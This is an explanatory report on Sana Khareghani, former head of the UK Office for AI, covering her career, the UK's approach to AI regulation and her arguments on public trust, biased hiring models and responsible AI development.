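# Sana Khareghani's talks, panels and interviews on trustworthy AI

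## Who is Sana Khareghani, and what record is there of her public speaking?

In 2018, Sana Khareghani became the first head of the UK government's Office for Artificial Intelligence (Office for AI), which coordinated government policy on the technology. She has since become Professor of Practice in AI at King's College London, policy lead for Responsible AI UK, a publicly funded research programme, and chief strategy officer of Era4, a company that provides computing capacity for AI. She has given interviews, joined panels and written articles on how Britain should build, regulate and use AI, and on what would make it trustworthy. AI is trustworthy if it gives people good grounds to rely on it, whether or not they actually trust it.

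She came to policy from technology and business. According to *Sana Khareghani*, a speaker page that the London technology festival CogX published while she was in office, she studied computer science, took an MBA at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and worked as a software engineer and then as a management consultant to senior officials in North America, Europe and the Middle East. She had worked in government before her 2018 appointment. Research Professional News described her at the time as "a civil servant and computer scientist", and the speakers' agency Champions Speakers dates her first government job, in the Cabinet Office, to 2013.

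### The Office for AI and what it had to deliver

The Office for AI was part of two government departments, one for business and energy (BEIS) and one for digital policy, culture and sport (DCMS). Its main task was to deliver the AI Sector Deal, an April 2018 package of £1 billion in support from government and industry. Research Professional News reported that Khareghani's job was to draw up an implementation plan for each section of the deal and decide how to measure progress.

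By mid-2019, according to the UK government's *AI Sector Deal One Year On* (2019), ministers had announced 16 new doctoral training centres to produce 1,000 PhDs over five years, and 2,500 places on AI and data conversion courses for people from other fields. The government had also published a guide to using AI in the public sector. With the non-profit Open Data Institute, it had run three pilots of "data trusts", legal structures in which an independent steward looks after data that several organisations want to use. The pilots dealt with the illegal wildlife trade, food waste, and public services in the London borough of Greenwich. The Office was also writing guidelines with the World Economic Forum on how governments should buy AI, and tested them at a meeting in Dalian, China.

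So from early on, her work included skills, data sharing and the adoption of AI by businesses, public services and individuals. The government's stated aims for the deal also included safe and ethical use, though independent advice on ethics came mainly from a separate body, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. None of this shows Khareghani's own views. The 2019 report is the government's account of its own progress, and its quotations come from ministers and advisers such as the computer scientist Dame Wendy Hall.

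CogX lists Khareghani as deputy director, while the 2019 report has a photograph of Dr Rannia Leontaridi, whose title is given as director for business growth and the Office for AI. Khareghani led the Office, but she apparently had a director above her as well as ministers in two departments, so what the Office published was not necessarily her personal position.

The Office also supported the AI Council, a committee of independent experts from companies, universities and the public sector, chaired by the entrepreneur Tabitha Goldstaub. The Council advised the government but had no statutory powers, and its members spoke for themselves rather than for their employers. The UK government's page *AI Council* lists three areas of focus: skills, safe and fair ways of sharing data, and public understanding of AI. The work on public understanding included tackling "negative perceptions" and raising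 confidence in the technology. The difference between raising confidence in AI and making AI deserve it becomes important in Khareghani's later writing. The Council met for the last time on 21 June 2023.

### When she left government

No announcement of Khareghani's departure has been found, so the best evidence of when she left is meeting attendance. The AI Council's minutes list her among the officials on 9 September 2019, 18 May 2021 and 9 September 2021. At the September 2021 meeting, the Council noted that the government had completed its commitments under the Sector Deal. It also discussed the National AI Strategy, a ten-year plan that the government published later that month, while she was still head.

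Khareghani's name does not appear in the AI Council's minutes of 28 April or 27 September 2022, and neither attendance list gives anyone the title of head of the Office. At the September meeting, the deputy head, Jill Carman, reported on the strategy. This suggests that Khareghani had left the Office, though she may simply have missed the meetings. Champions Speakers lists her as director of a firm called SKB Advisory from 2022, which also suggests she had left.

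Khareghani probably left her post as head between September 2021 and April 2022, and certainly by March 2023. The first firm date is 20 March 2023, from Global Government Forum's *Innovation 2023 five minutes with… Sana Khareghani* (2023), a written interview for a site aimed at civil servants. The interviewer introduces her as the former head, and she says she has "now returned to industry".

The timing of her departure affects how much credit or blame she can take for the AI regulation white paper, the government's March 2023 proposal to have existing regulators apply shared principles to AI without a new AI law. In her 2024 journal article *How the UK set out to regulate AI*, Khareghani writes that the outline of the framework took shape while she was head, and that she had left by the time the government published it.

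### Her posts since then

By autumn 2023 she had two new affiliations. CompTIA, a trade association for the IT industry, put her on the programme of its London conference on 3 October and introduced her as Professor of Practice in AI at King's and policy lead for Responsible AI UK. Universities generally give the title Professor of Practice to people whose standing comes from professional experience rather than an academic career.

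Responsible AI UK funds and connects research on responsible AI. Khareghani uses the term to mean AI whose fairness, accountability, transparency and wider effects people consider from data collection onward. Her biographies from 2023 and mid-2024 list the programme's grant as £31 million, and later ones list it as £35 million. Her role there has had several names. The King's Institute for Artificial Intelligence's *Annual Report 2024* (2024) describes her as leading on policy and public engagement, and Responsible AI UK's profile *Professor Sana Khareghani* also lists her as deputy chair of its Ambassadors Council. She is a trustee of the Institute for the Future of Work and a board member of Technovation, a non-profit that brings girls and women from underrepresented communities into technology.

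Khareghani's newest post is at Era4. London Tech Week's speaker page for the June 2026 event, *Sana Khareghani*, lists her as chief strategy officer and describes the company as a supplier of lower-carbon, high-performance compute, meaning the chips, data centres and power needed to train and run AI systems.

Each job gives her a reason to care about the subject and also a stake in it. As head of the Office for AI she answered for a government programme and could hardly have criticised it freely. Her professorship leaves her much freer to do so. At Responsible AI UK she speaks for a programme that depends on public money, so the case for responsible AI is also a case for funding the programme. Her stake is most direct at Era4, a compute company that gains when ministers and businesses decide the country needs more compute. This doesn't mean that she holds her views because of her employers,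 and for compute there is some evidence against it. According to a second Responsible AI UK profile, which doesn't mention Era4, she used to co-chair a taskforce on AI compute at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

Her biographies also differ on her role in UK AI investment. London Tech Week says she "supported" £1 billion of it. Responsible AI UK says she led a team that invested the £1 billion, and MBRF, a Dubai foundation, gives the figure as nearly £1 billion on an undated speaker page. This is probably the Sector Deal money. If so, some of it came from industry, and "supported" is the safest description of the three.

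### Where she has spoken

Little has turned up from her time in office, although she did speak in public then. Besides the CogX listing, the Whitehall and Industry Group's *Virtual Live Briefing with Sana Khareghani* (2021) announces an online event where she was to discuss the AI Roadmap, a set of recommendations from the AI Council. The group keeps its report of the briefing for members. No speech, podcast or press quotation in her own words from 2018 to 2022 has turned up, but more may well exist, so we can't judge from this how much she said at the time.

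For the later years, the main problem is telling whether she appeared at an event or was only invited. A listing is good evidence that the organisers expected her, but it doesn't show what she said. The CogX Festival's speaker page *Sana Khareghani* gives the dates 12 to 14 September but no year. It is probably from 2023, since Champions Speakers lists her at CogX that year and the page's biography is nearly word for word the one CompTIA used a few weeks later.

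Two panels are better documented because people involved wrote about them afterwards. MBRF's *Knowledge Summit 2024 explores the impact of AI and quantum computing* (2024) places her on a policy panel in Dubai, and its *Day 2 of Knowledge Summit 2024 discusses AI's takeover* (2024) dates the summit's second day to 19 November. The Alan Turing Institute lists her as a speaker at its showcase, AI UK 2025, and Patty Holley, who was in the audience, describes the panel in the Jean Golding Institute's *JGI reflects on AI UK 2025* (2025).

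The agency's page is the only source for three other engagements, and it is not reliable on detail. It lists the pillars of the National AI Strategy as skills, access to data, international collaboration and leadership by the AI Council. But according to the minutes of September 2021, the three pillars were investment in the AI ecosystem, the spread of AI across the economy, and a regulatory framework that favours innovation and protects the public.

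| Date | Event | Her post then | Subject | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undated | CogX | Head, Office for AI | No title | CogX listing |
| 3 March 2021 (date of notice) | WIG online briefing | Head, Office for AI | AI Roadmap, adoption | WIG notice; report for members only |
| 2022 | AI UK | Unclear | Unknown | Champions Speakers only; unconfirmed |
| 21 March 2023 | Innovation 2023, London | Former head, in industry | Innovation in AI | Full text of Global Government Forum interview from the day before; the organisers promised the event on demand |
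| 12–14 September, probably 2023 | CogX Festival, London | King's, Responsible AI UK | No title | CogX Festival listing |
| 3 October 2023 | CompTIA conference, London | King's, Responsible AI UK | No title | CompTIA listing |
| June 2024 (journal issue) | Foundation for Science and Technology | King's, Responsible AI UK | UK regulation of AI | Full text by Khareghani |
| 2024 | TAIFA Summit | King's, Responsible AI UK | Unknown | Champions Speakers only; unconfirmed |
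| 2024 | WoMENAIT panel | King's, Responsible AI UK | Responsible AI | Champions Speakers only; unconfirmed |
| November 2024 | Knowledge Summit, Dubai | King's, Responsible AI UK | Policies for AI-driven economies | Organiser's report from MBRF |
| 2025 | AI UK | King's | Future of UK research | Attendee's report from the Jean Golding Institute |
| 10 June 2026 | London Tech Week, two sessions | Era4, King's, Responsible AI UK | Company data strategies; turning UK AI ambition into growth | London Tech Week listing |

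The Foundation for Science and Technology text reads like a talk, but Khareghani names no event where she gave it, so June 2024 is only its publication date and the text may be older. King's has also published her *AI for Everybody*, an undated article about inequality and AI governance. She signs it as a professor and former head of the Office, so she wrote it after leaving government.

### How far the record goes

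Claims about her views can therefore rest on three texts, all from after her time in government: the interview of March 2023, the journal article of June 2024 and the King's article. The interview consists of short written answers to set questions, with no follow-up questions, and several of the answers are about working life in general.

The closest record of Khareghani's own words in office is the Council's minutes of September 2021, in which the secretariat summarised her update as head of the Office in indirect speech. The update was mostly announcements. She thanked members for gathering views, mentioned that Sir Patrick Vallance had become National Technology Adviser, asked members to tell their networks about a new law on national security and investment, and said a consultation on data rules was coming. Her deputy for strategy presented the National AI Strategy.

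The 2024 article looks back at her years in office, and she saw first-hand how the white paper began. But she wrote it at least a year after leaving, when the finished policy was already public, and people in that position tend to remember the parts that lasted. The article is better evidence of what she thought in 2024 than of what she would have told an audience in 2020.

The record of her speaking since she joined Era4 is just as thin. It has only the titles of the two London Tech Week sessions, which the organisers may have written, so it doesn't yet show whether she talks about compute differently now that she works for a company that provides it.

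## What does she say the UK needs in order to benefit from AI?

Khareghani's shortest answer is building blocks, adoption and governance. She gave it in an interview on 20 March 2023, when she was back in industry. Global Government Forum asked what she most wanted to discuss at its conference the next day, and she said she wanted to hear how other countries were using AI in public services, dividing the subject into those three parts. By building blocks she meant infrastructure, "from data to compute", and by adoption she meant getting AI into use across sectors. She thought countries that got all three right could use AI on some of the most pressing problems of the time, and would get there faster if they shared what they learned.

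Her three dimensions match the three pillars of the UK government's 2021 *National AI Strategy*, in the same order: investment, spread across the economy, and governance.

So she kept nearly the whole official framework after she left, at least as a way of organising the subject. The main difference is in the first item, where Khareghani named only data and compute. The UK government assumed that progress in AI depends on access to people, data, compute and finance, and its summary for UK Parliament starts the first pillar with getting more people to work with AI. This is weak evidence that she changed her mind, since she was giving examples in a two-paragraph answer about other countries. She also ran the office behind the strategy, so the government may have taken the three-way division from her.

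Her tone differs from that of the strategy, which is about keeping Britain a "science and AI superpower", while most of what she praised in the interview was foreign. Estonia inspired her most, for its digital government, its public services, and its continued innovation as new technologies arrive. She also liked that Estonians, in her account, understand that AI is "not magic dust" and is only one ingredient of a solution. For example, a ministry that wants to cut waiting times may need better records and a simpler process before it needs an AI model, and after those changes it may not need the model.

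She admired the terms on which professors work at the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which runs a network of researchers. They can move into new areas, start companies and own a share of them, while remaining respected academics. She admitted that people can do this elsewhere, but not as easily. She also admired Canada's visa for experts, which she said takes a week and lets a spouse or partner work too. Both examples are about attracting and keeping skilled people, so they partly fill the gap in her list. They are also nearly all she has said on the record about skills. She has said nothing on the record about how Britain should train its own workforce, although training was a large part of the Sector Deal she had managed.

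### Data and compute

Her fullest remarks on data and compute are in *What does sovereignty actually mean?* (2026), an interview released on 15 January by *Technology Now*, a weekly podcast from the American computer company Hewlett Packard Enterprise. She was then chief strategy officer of Carbon3.ai, which turns old industrial and energy sites in the UK into data centres that run on renewable power. By June she had the same title at Era4. Era4 may be a new name for Carbon3.ai, but this is a guess based on how similar the two companies seem.

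"Sovereignty" here usually means a country's control over its own data and technology. Khareghani called it a jargon word and said its meaning depends on the problem you're trying to solve. In her first example, a government that holds its citizens' health data will care where the data is stored, who can see it, how they use it and what security protects it. In her second, someone teaching a machine to spot recyclable cardboard boxes probably won't mind if the pictures of boxes are stored abroad. But they may have written valuable software that they want to keep control of, so sovereignty over the software still matters to them.

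She also described how the government's thinking had changed. When it set up the Government Digital Service, the unit that builds online public services, it had strict rules to keep government data in the country. Now, she said, people ask whether storing data in the UK is enough. She didn't explain why it might not be, but the usual worry is that a foreign company running a data centre in Britain may still have to obey orders from its home government.

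This is a sensible way to think about the problem, and it is also a good sales pitch for her company. Khareghani went straight from the question to her company's answer, which is compute that stays "under UK jurisdiction" on land and power the company owns. To her credit, she said that only some parts of a government's work need secure systems under its own control, and that every government will want a choice of suppliers across the whole range.

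Khareghani wants the UK to build data centres at several sites. When the host suggested putting one enormous data centre in the middle of the country, she replied that this would give an attacker an easy way to take down the backbone of every AI application in the UK. She compared data centres to railways, roads and electricity pylons, which have to be strong because other things depend on them, and pointed out that the government now classes data centres as critical national infrastructure.

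Her case that a data centre benefits its area is less convincing. She admitted that the jobs in building and running one are not the interesting part. She said the real gain comes from the companies, science parks and research programmes that gather around a local supply of compute. That may be true, but she named no town where it has happened and gave no figures. Most users reach compute over a network, so it isn't obvious why a start-up would move to be near the building. The host suggested that some AI work needs to be close to the machines, but Khareghani didn't develop the point.

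Although she sells compute, she said there is "a real question" over whether adding more data and compute keeps making models smarter. She worried that the industry was racing towards a goal nobody had defined, and would rather see the effort go into problems people already understand, such as hunger and access to water. She thought AI is well suited to science, because science has many rules.

Her other recorded remark on access is in the undated King's College London article, which she wrote as a professor. In it she credited industry with leading the way in sharing data and powerful computing. On the podcast she stressed instead that the customer needs alternatives to the big suppliers, though the two views are compatible. Only the titles of her June 2026 London Tech Week sessions are available, so they add nothing on this point.

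### Adoption starts with the problem

In the podcast Khareghani returned to the idea she had praised in Estonia almost three years earlier. She advised any organisation, public or private, to begin with the challenge it faces, then ask whether it needs technology at all and, if so, what kind and whether that kind is AI. It should only then look at where its data comes from, what the data looks like and how important it is. She thought organisations give themselves too little credit. They look at what others are doing and assume they have to move fast, when they are the ones who know their own field.

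This is slightly at odds with the strategy's second pillar. A government that wants AI in every sector and region will tend to count adoption as success, but by Khareghani's test, a hospital that examines its problem carefully and decides against AI has also done well. She doesn't treat waiting as safe, however. In the same interview, she cited the bookseller that became an online grocer as a warning that technology lets competitors come from unexpected places. She didn't say how an organisation should weigh that threat against her advice to slow down.

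### Why she thinks adoption needs regulation

The main source on governance is the June 2024 journal article from her time at King's, in which Khareghani explains how the Office for AI arrived at the outline of the AI regulation white paper.

She says companies considering AI won't innovate without clear guidelines, because none wants to be the first to change something and then discover that the regulator objects. She cites finance, where the government had to create "sandboxes" to get innovation going. In a sandbox, a firm tries out a new product under the regulator's supervision and finds out early whether it is allowed. She therefore sees regulation as a condition of adoption, and this is what she takes "pro-innovation" to mean.

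The next question is who should regulate AI. Britain already had many regulators with expertise in their own areas. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) was leading on data, and bodies such as the medicines regulator, the MHRA, were looking at how AI appeared in their sectors. The Office for AI spent a lot of time with them, and those conversations led it to regulate AI by context, which means looking at what a system does in a particular sector. It also wanted the rules to be risk-based, simple, predictable and easy to adapt. She says the government wanted to work out the approach with the regulators "rather than coming in hard".

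But the same conversations showed that regulators were unclear about their remits and inconsistent with one another. Her last step is therefore that they must coordinate, so that everyone knows where one regulator's job ends and another's begins, and so that regulators can help each other. She says the government created the "Digital Regulation Coordination Forum" for this purpose, but she seems to have misremembered. The body is called the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, and the regulators set it up in 2020, well before the white paper.

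Taken literally, the claim that there can be no adoption without appropriate regulation is too strong. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights found that the law on AI was "patchy and confused", and that businesses and public authorities were already using AI in ways that affect every part of people's lives. Plenty of adoption has therefore gone ahead without clear rules. It is much more plausible that cautious organisations in heavily regulated fields, such as banking and medicine, hold back until the rules are clear. There is some support for this in the UK government's white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), which reported complaints from industry that the lack of common AI rules caused uncertainty and could stifle innovation.

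### The five principles and a hiring tool

The white paper of 29 March 2023 set out five principles:

- AI systems should be safe, secure and robust
- they should be transparent and explainable, to a degree that suits the use
- they should treat people fairly
- someone should oversee them and be accountable for what they do
- people should be able to challenge their decisions and seek redress

Recruitment is a good way to illustrate the principles in Khareghani's article, which has no worked example. Suppose an employer in 2023 buys software that ranks job applicants by their CVs. Under the first principle, the ranking should work reliably and be hard to trick. Transparency means telling applicants about the software and being able to explain a low score. Fairness means not marking people down for their sex or race. Somebody at the company has to answer for the results, and a rejected applicant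 needs a way to challenge them.

Checking this hiring tool shows why Khareghani wants regulators to coordinate. The ICO is involved because CVs are personal data, and the Equality and Human Rights Commission because it deals with discrimination in hiring. If a recruitment agency runs the software, the inspectorate for employment agencies may be involved too. Their concerns can also conflict. To find out whether the tool is unfair to disabled applicants, the employer needs to know who is disabled, but data protection law requires it to be careful about collecting such sensitive information. An employer with separate advice from two regulators could easily decide that the safest thing is not to test.

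Coordination alone won't fix the harder problem of harms that no regulator is clearly responsible for stopping. Suppose the tool handles data lawfully and doesn't discriminate, but ranks applicants almost at random. It fails the first principle and applicants lose jobs because of it, but it's hard to say which regulator should step in.

Khareghani can take some credit for the outline of this system, but less for its final form. The government first published its proposals in a 2022 policy paper, probably after she had left. That paper proposed little central coordination, and many respondents wanted more. The white paper therefore added central functions inside government, such as monitoring how the framework performs, assessing risks across the economy and supporting sandboxes. These seem to owe more to the responses than to her time in office. She had also left before the AI Safety Summit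 at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and the government's response to the white paper consultation a few months later, and she describes both as an outsider.

### Gaps, duties and capacity

The Joint Committee on Human Rights criticised the part of the design that Khareghani had said needed to be strong. It found that many regulators deal with some harms from AI but no single body coordinates them, so people whose cases no regulator covers get no redress. It also objected that AI developers can pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems. In the hiring case, the employer would be liable for software it didn't build and may not be able to inspect. The committee wanted an AI Bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses.

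The UK government had expected some of this when it wrote its 2023 white paper. It argued that regulators know their own sectors best, and that legislating too early would burden businesses and slow the government's response to changes in the technology. It ruled out a new AI regulator and left the principles without legal force at first. It expected to make regulators give "due regard" to the principles later, when Parliament had time, unless monitoring showed this was unnecessary. That duty would have applied only to regulators, who could still use their judgement, and would have put no new obligation on a company that sells hiring software.

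This is in tension with Khareghani's own reasoning. If firms hold back because they don't know what the regulator will accept, principles that each regulator may apply in its own way, and has no legal duty to apply, look like a weak remedy. She might reply that joint guidance can give firms the certainty they need faster than an Act of Parliament. The article doesn't address the objection. She says that the UK started with applications while the EU and the US took other approaches, that it "doesn't matter where we start", and that the answer is probably somewhere in the middle.

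It does seem to matter, though, for the most capable general-purpose models. The same model can screen CVs and write code, and a regulator that looks only at one use will never examine the model as a whole. *Guardrails for growth*, which MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published on 18 November 2026, lists ten gaps in the UK's arrangements for AI safety. They include the lack of any legal power to inspect models, require incident reports or halt a release. The government's AI Security Institute tests advanced models, but it isn't a regulator and depends on companies to cooperate.

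Capacity is a problem whichever approach the UK takes. In 2024 Khareghani wrote that the government still needed help in many areas of AI and had room for more expertise, though its response to the consultation included money for regulators. Kanishka Narayan, the Minister for Artificial Intelligence, has since made the same point in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), a speech at Imperial College London on 12 October. Narayan recalled that early laws to protect child workers achieved little until Britain appointed factory inspectors in 1833, starting with only four. Narayan fairly concluded that laws don't work without institutions that have the expertise to act, although the inspectors also had laws to enforce.

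### Where the law stands in December 2026

The UK still has no general AI law, and ministers have not announced a bill to create one. In a letter of 23 September, the minister told MPs that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions" open (Narayan, 2026), and in the October speech promised to legislate "wherever necessary". The official statement to Parliament on the day of the speech, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), was more modest. It announced more use of AI to find weaknesses in government systems and plans for responding when AI agents cause serious harm. The only legislation it mentioned was the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then in the House of Lords, which protects essential services such as health, energy and drinking water. Ministers were considering how to use the bill to get near misses reported and AI incidents properly understood.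 A week later they tabled an amendment on AI cyber incidents, with the detail to follow in secondary legislation, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

On 6 December the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, went further and rejected calls for a law on the most advanced models. He told the BBC that it was "not as easy" as passing a law and seeing the risks disappear (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, Press Association). According to *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* (Constantin, 2026), the main fear was that Britain would lose access to those models. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, disagrees and says Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

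In 2023 the government held back because it worried about burdening businesses at home, and now it holds back because it worries about suppliers abroad. No comment from Khareghani on this argument has turned up, but it points to a gap in her building blocks. She has talked about who controls the data and who owns the data centre, but not about who supplies the models. Most of the leading models come from American and Chinese companies, and a data centre on British land, with British power and under British law, would still need to run one of them.

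## Why does she tie the benefits of AI to public trust, and what does she ask of developers?

Khareghani ties the benefits of AI to public trust because AI only helps people if somebody uses it, and she thinks the public won't take up a technology they have no confidence in. She makes this case most fully in *AI for Everybody*, an article for *Reimagining AI Futures*, a series from the informatics department at King's College London. The article accompanies a video that, according to the series page, also covers the skills the country needs to develop. The article leaves skills out, so she has probably said more about training than her written work suggests.

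Khareghani probably wrote the article in the second half of 2023, as a professor at King's; two colleagues' contributions help to date it. In a video for the series *Reimagining AI Futures*, Modgil calls the UK's AI Safety Summit "upcoming", and Cook, in the same series, refers to the November 2023 summit as "this year's". Modgil's essay *Beyond silos* (2023), which has almost the same introduction as the video, is dated 16 November.

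### From benefits back to trust

Khareghani argues that AI could transform productivity, at work and elsewhere, but that the size of the effect depends on how many people adopt it, and adoption depends on public confidence. To have that confidence, she says, people need to feel that they understand AI, that it is "safe and responsible", and that it helps with the challenges they face.

Any one of these conditions can fail while the others hold. A patient may understand what a hospital's chatbot does and believe it is safe, but still ignore it because she only wanted an earlier appointment.

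Khareghani thinks the people in charge communicate poorly about AI and don't do enough to include civil society (charities, unions, community groups and so on) in creating solutions. She says it is up to government, industry and AI experts to fix this, and warns that otherwise both the adoption of AI and its benefits will be limited. She is responsible for some of that work herself at Responsible AI UK.

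Explaining a useless product better may help people understand it, but won't make it useful. To build something useful, developers have to find out what people's problems are first, which is why including civil society matters so much to her argument. Yet when she names the bodies working to make AI responsible, she lists only academia, government and industry, and brings in civil society later.

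Cook argues that communication is poor because a few rich companies control the messaging about AI and present their products as scientific discoveries. If Cook is right, asking industry to communicate more could make things worse, a possibility Khareghani doesn't consider. She thinks companies talk about ethics because technologists are moving faster than regulators, and she wants them to keep discussing ethics.

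### Does trust lead to use?

A poll gives her argument some support. Ipsos questioned 3,727 UK adults for the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, between 30 May and 4 June 2025. Margetts and Mökander (2025) report in *New report calls for decisive government action to help build public trust* that 38% named a lack of trust in AI's outputs as the main barrier to adoption, more than named any other barrier. They also report that 56% of people who had never used AI saw it as a risk to society, compared with 26% of weekly users.

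The gap between those two groups has several possible explanations. People who think AI is dangerous may avoid it, as Khareghani supposes. Using AI may instead make people relaxed about it, in which case the best way to build trust is to get people to try it. Or something else may explain both. Regular users were more likely to be young, male and well paid, and people like that may have jobs where AI is useful. A six-day poll can't separate these explanations. Researchers would need to follow the same people over time, or give AI tools to a randomly chosen group and see whether their trust changed.

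The 38% figure is more direct because people named the barrier themselves. But distrust of AI's outputs is narrower than the lack of confidence Khareghani describes. A solicitor who avoids a chatbot because it invents court cases needs a more accurate chatbot, and explaining how it works might only confirm the decision to avoid it.

People also use things they have doubts about. In the poll, 26% of adults used AI weekly, and 26% of those weekly users saw it as a risk to society. Multiplying the two gives about 7% of adults, or roughly 250 of the people polled, who used AI every week while thinking this. Seeing a risk to society isn't quite the same as distrusting the tool on your own phone, but it clearly doesn't stop everyone. Margetts also says that people are adopting AI tools faster than any earlier digital technology. (The article is inconsistent about how many had used AI in the past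 year. Margetts says half, and elsewhere the figure is less than half.)

Some people affected by AI have no choice about it. An employer can use software to rank CVs even if job applicants distrust it. Khareghani's argument gives a company good reason to care about the trust of customers, who can go elsewhere, but much less reason to care about the trust of applicants or benefit claimants, who may have the most to lose from a biased system. The case for treating them fairly has to be that harming them is wrong, whatever the effect on adoption.

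So the poll supports the claim that distrust probably keeps some people away from AI when they are free to avoid it, which is weaker than Khareghani's claim. Margetts adds that enthusiasm for AI is strongly related to trust in public institutions to manage and regulate it. This is also a correlation, but it fits Khareghani's view that adoption needs regulation.

### Winning trust and deserving it

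In the passage on adoption, Khareghani writes that the public need to "feel confident", and most of what she proposes to achieve this is communication. Taken alone, this is an argument for winning trust, which a good enough advertising campaign could do.

But most of the article is about what developers should do to make AI responsible, and little of that would be necessary if she only wanted people to feel better about it. She seems to want AI to deserve trust first and the public to know about it afterwards, though she doesn't say so directly. The Tony Blair Institute's recommendations are clearer. Margetts and Mökander describe a plan to make AI systems worthy of trust, through safety testing and proportionate regulation, together with a national programme to improve public attitudes.

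Khareghani also doesn't discuss what to do when people trust AI too much. Responsible AI UK's *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a white paper produced with the European Trustworthy AI Association, says that trust changes with the situation. It warns that chatbots can sound very human but fail in ways that humans don't, so users may expect the wrong things of them. Honest communication would then have to include telling people when not to rely on a system. That could reduce adoption, at least for a while, so it is hard to justify if the reason for building trust is to increase adoption.

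Not all opposition to AI comes from misunderstanding it. King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI*, a poll about the future of work, found that one in five Britons think AI will cause civil unrest. Someone who expects to lose their job to AI may understand the technology very well. For them, the most important of Khareghani's conditions is the third, that AI should help with people's own problems.

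### Her demands on developers

Khareghani wants developers to ask "Does the world need this?" before they design their next model. She takes the idea from the 1993 film *Jurassic Park*, in which a character complains that the scientists who brought back dinosaurs asked only whether they could, not whether they should.

This is a sensible question about a product with one purpose, such as software for sorting job applications. The developer can ask whether employers have a problem with sorting applications, and whether applicants would be better off. It's harder to answer for a general-purpose model, which people will use for thousands of things its makers haven't thought of. Some uses will be valuable and others harmful, and the developer can't know the balance beforehand. Khareghani also doesn't say who should decide, and a developer with investors to satisfy will usually conclude that the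 world needs its product.

Involving the people who will use a system, or live with its decisions, would make the answer more credible. Responsible AI UK found that involving them from the start makes systems significantly more trustworthy and usable, but that this is still the exception, especially for large general-purpose models.

If a developer does go ahead, she wants it to build in fairness, accountability and transparency from data collection onward. Mistakes in data are hard to repair later. For example, if a company didn't record which manager rejected an applicant, or why, nobody can check years later whether the decision was fair.

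The Responsible AI UK white paper describes wide agreement on such principles but says they are difficult to measure and sometimes conflict. Making a model more transparent, for example, can make it perform worse. Smaller developers have to meet the same expectations as large companies without the ethics committees that large companies often have. Khareghani's article gives no advice on what a small firm should do first or what it should give up when two principles conflict.

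### How a hiring model can learn from past imbalance

Her main example is an AI model that reviews job applications. She says its makers must take "active steps" to correct biases that come from the small number of women in past data, or the model will reinforce inequality at work.

She gives no figures, but an invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose 900 men and 100 women have applied to a company over the years. Its managers hired 180 of the men (20%) and 10 of the women (10%), although the women were just as well qualified. The company then trains a model on these records to predict which applicants its managers would hire.

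From these records, the model learns that a man is twice as likely to be hired. Now 50 men and 50 women apply, all equally good, and the company wants to interview 15 of them. If nothing else distinguishes their CVs, the model gives each man a score of 20% and each woman a score of 10%. The company picks the 15 applicants with the highest scores, all of whom are men. The managers were biased, but they did hire some women. Ranking applicants by the model's scores turns a two-to-one advantage for men into the complete exclusion of women. Real CVs differ in many ways, so the effect would usually be smaller.

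Deleting everyone's sex from the records may not help, because the model can infer it from other clues, such as a women's football team or a gap for maternity leave. The company could instead give more weight to the records of the women it hired. If each of those 10 records counts 2.25 times, the women's hiring rate becomes 22.5 out of 112.5, which is 20%, the same as the men's. That is reasonable here because the example assumes the women were equally qualified. A real company would need evidence of this from a source other than its old hiring decisions.

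In this example, most of the damage comes from the managers, not from the small number of women in the data, which Khareghani blames. If the managers had hired 20 of the 100 women, men and women would have been hired at the same 20% rate, and the data would have given the model no basis for favouring men, even though women were only a tenth of the applicants. The model might still be worse at recognising a strong female candidate, since it would have only 20 successful women to learn from, compared with 180 successful men. More records would help with that, but more records from the same biased managers would only strengthen the bias the model learns.

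### The Global South

Khareghani makes a similar argument about countries, worrying that AI could widen the digital divide between the richer Global North and the poorer Global South. Many governments in the South, she writes, can't make AI a priority while they are dealing with poverty, security, health and welfare. Funding for AI is uneven, as is access to the digital platforms that produce much of its training data. As a result, a minority of the world's people design AI and supply its data, and they build it for their own problems or, "worse yet", build solutions and then look for problems.

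Khareghani calls for international collaboration that includes these countries, with Britain taking an active role. She names no country or project, and doesn't say who should pay. She wants people included in both the data and the design process. A foreign company could collect millions of photographs of crops in Kenya, train a model on them, and sell it to Kenyan farmers who had no say in what it does. That would make the data more representative but still leave the farmers out of the design. Including them in the design is probably harder, because it means giving up some control over what gets built.

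### Matching the model to the problem

Large models and the data they need add to carbon emissions, so she also wants developers to count environmental effects as part of responsible AI and to make their solutions no larger than the problem requires. A clinic that wants to predict which patients will miss appointments, for instance, may need only a simple statistical model that runs on a laptop.

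The article gives no figures for emissions and no way to decide when a model is too big. Training a large model takes a lot of energy, but thousands of organisations can then share it, which may be less wasteful than each of them training its own. Her rule works best when a small model would clearly be enough.

Black, another colleague, argues in *Reimagining AI Futures* for combining models that learn from data with older "symbolic" systems, which reason from explicit rules. Black thinks such hybrids could take less energy to train and would be easier for people to check.

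### What she means by safety

In *AI for Everybody*, Khareghani seems to use "safe" in its everyday sense, for AI that doesn't hurt people or the world around them. She doesn't define the word, but she pairs it with "responsible", and the harms she describes are biased hiring, exclusion and carbon emissions.

Black uses "safe" more strictly, for AI with formal, technical guarantees that it will behave as intended and stay within set limits. In the hiring example, if the company intended its model to copy past managers, the model could behave as intended and still reject qualified women. It might count as safe in Black's sense, but Black would not call it trusted, because that requires well-placed confidence that a system won't make inequality worse. Khareghani would call its effect irresponsible.

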